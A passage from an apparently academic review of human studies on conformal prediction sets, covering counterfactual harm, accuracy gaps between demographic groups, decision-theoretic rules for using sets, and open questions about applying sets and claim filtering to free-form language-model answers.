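Under the strict version, accuracy is the coverage multiplied by the chance that a person picks the right answer when the set contains it. Suppose that chance is 88% with the large sets needed for 95% coverage, 96% with the smaller sets at 90%, and 99% with the even smaller sets at 80%. Accuracy is then 84%, 86% and 79%, so 90% coverage is the best of the three. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore choose α by testing different values on people. To learn faster, they assume that someone who finds the right answer in a set would also find it in any smaller set that still contains it.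 Each response then provides information about many values of α.

When a strict set omits the right answer, a person who would have been right alone is certain to be wrong. If the sets omit the right answer for 10% of images and people would have recognised half of those, the rate of this harm is 5%. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use conformal risk control to limit this rate. Using answers from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between reducing this harm and the accuracy the system could achieve.

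The restriction also makes a loss of coverage more harmful. On Zhang and colleagues' hardest images, the top ten labels included the right one only 20% of the time. A strict system using those lists could therefore have been right on at most 20% of the images, whereas people without help were right on 52%.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

In a second trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether sets help equally with questions about different groups of people. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: recognising a person's occupation from a photograph, recognising it from a short biography, and recognising an actor's emotion from a recording. They grouped the people in the photographs by age, and those in the biographies and recordings by gender.

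For each task, 50 people had no help and 150 saw one of three kinds of set, all with about 90% coverage overall. One kind used a single conformal threshold. Another used a separate threshold for each group, to equalise coverage. The third used a probability cutoff tuned to a chosen average set size. For each kind of set, the researchers measured how much it multiplied each group's odds of a right answer, then divided the largest multiplier by the smallest. A result of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

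| Task | One conformal threshold | Equal coverage | Chosen average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Occupation from a biography | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Emotion from a recording | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Equalising coverage widened the accuracy gap between groups on all three tasks. On the photograph task, it multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.37 for younger people and by 0.91 for older people. If both groups started at 60% accuracy, the younger group would rise to 67% and the older group would fall to 58%. The decline for older people was not statistically significant.

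The likely reason is that a group the model finds hard needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and people are less accurate with larger sets. With photographs, equalising coverage raised the largest gap in average set size between groups from 0.75 options to 3.16. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set sizes, or how often each group gets a single-option set. But their results for biographies don't fit this explanation well. Sets tuned to an average size differed by only 0.01 options between men and women, yet the gap in benefit was as large as with equal coverage. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since there were 50 people per cell and the ratios weren't tested for significance.

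The same conflict could arise with text when each topic has its own threshold.

### What a reader should do with a set

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a doctor who misses a melanoma makes a much worse mistake than one who refers a harmless rash to a specialist. They argue for judging decisions instead by their expected value, given what the person knew at the time. By that standard, it is unclear how someone should use a prediction set.

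Suppose a model gives a doctor the set {harmless rash, melanoma}. Prescribing a cream is worth 100 if the problem is a rash and 0 if it is melanoma. A referral is worth 95 either way. If p is the probability of melanoma, the cream has an expected value of 100(1−p), so the doctor should refer the patient whenever p is above 5%. A calibrated probability would be enough to decide, but the set doesn't include one. Given the same set with the same coverage, a doctor who treats the two diagnoses as equally likely would refer the patient, while one who knows that the rash is 60 times as common would prescribe the cream.

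The stated coverage doesn't fill this gap, because it is an average over many cases. People in the first Cresswell trial read on screen that "there is a 92% probability" that the answer was in the set shown, but the true probability could be lower for some sets, particularly the larger ones.

Hullman and colleagues add that a doctor often knows things the model doesn't, such as how a patient's skin has changed over the past month. This is a problem for probabilities too, since one calibrated on the photograph alone may be wrong once the doctor considers the history. At the other extreme, someone who fully understood how symptoms relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from a set. Sets can only help people between these extremes, and what they should do depends on what they already know.

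Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, had published a defence of sets a month earlier. They consider someone who wants a promise about the value of the outcome rather than the highest average. Let u(a, y) be the value of taking action a when the truth is y. The person chooses an action a(x) for each case x, together with a promised value ν(x), so that

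P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1−α,

and tries to make the average promise as high as possible. If all they know is that the sets have coverage 1−α, with α below 50%, the best rule is to look at the worst outcome in the set for each action and take the action whose worst outcome is best. In the example, the cream's worst outcome is 0 and the referral's is 95, so the doctor refers the patient and can promise a value of 95.

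A second theorem shows that this person loses nothing by seeing a set instead of the full probabilities, as long as the set is designed for the decision. The ideal set depends on the available actions and their values, so two people with different priorities may need different sets. Ordinary conformal sets are generally not ideal, so Kiyani and colleagues give a conformal method for building better ones. They report good results on medical diagnosis and recommendation data, but they didn't test whether people would follow the rule.

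The rule also gives no weight to outcomes outside the set. If melanoma has a probability of 8% and the set contains only the rash, the rule selects the cream, worth 92 on average, instead of the referral, worth 95. If melanoma has a probability of 2% but is in the set, the rule selects the referral even though the cream is worth 98 on average. The two papers therefore disagree more about what people want than about the mathematics. Hullman and colleagues accept the result and say that such caution may suit some medical decisions, but they see no single best way to use a set for someone who wants the best average outcome.

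### From labels to free-form text

A limited search found no trial from 2026 or earlier that showed people conformal sets of free-form answers from a language model. There are several reasons to doubt that the results for sets of labels apply to free-form answers.

Free-form answers take much longer to read than short labels. At 240 words a minute, one 150-word answer takes about 40 seconds and seven take more than four minutes. Differences between paragraphs can also be much harder to spot than differences between labels, and people struggled to find the right label among 30 short ones.

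Unlike labels, which are mutually exclusive, text answers can also overlap, even after the method groups them by meaning. Two answers may each contain one error and be correct where the other is wrong. A reader could combine their correct parts, but could just as easily combine their errors. The decision rule for cautious readers is also hard to apply, because someone would have to work out the value of acting on each answer.

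Readers may also be unable to recognise the right answer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always finds the right answer if the set contains it, and someone who picks from the set at random. With 90% coverage and four answers per set, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the random picker 22.5%. Most people can recognise a dog in a blurred photograph, but people usually ask a chatbot for a date or a drug dose because they don't know it.

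Readers of a filtered response don't have to choose among answers, but they may not notice that something is missing. Suppose a model lists four side effects of a medicine and warns against drinking alcohol with it. If the warning is true but gets a low confidence score, the filter deletes it. The remaining text is fluent and contains nothing false, so it counts as a success, yet a reader could reasonably conclude that alcohol is safe. Filters often remove a large share of true claims, so such omissions may be common.

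The closest evidence comes from studies of factuality indicators, which are design features that help people judge whether a chatbot's statements are true. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that removing incorrect information can increase trust in a response, which is worrying if readers assume the shortened response is complete. It also summarises a study in which highlighting uncertain parts made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

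In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed people a response with a factuality score for each part. Those who had thought the response was accurate trusted the model less once the scores showed its errors. However, the researchers wrote both the response and the scores by hand, so the scores were more reliable than a real system's would be.

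Highlighting can also mislead. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had a model highlight the facts in its answer that came from the question. With the highlights, people with limited time recognised correct answers faster and more accurately, but when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to convince them it was right. None of these findings shows how people would respond to a conformal guarantee, but they suggest that the display can change which mistakes readers make.

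A trial could compare one full answer, a set of answers, a response with claims removed without notice, and the same response with the gaps marked. It would need about 100 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on GoEmotions. The first Cresswell trial and its follow-ups paid 600 people a total of £1,500, so a similar test of general-knowledge answers should be affordable, even if reading takes several times as long. Recruiting doctors to judge filtered medical advice would cost far more.
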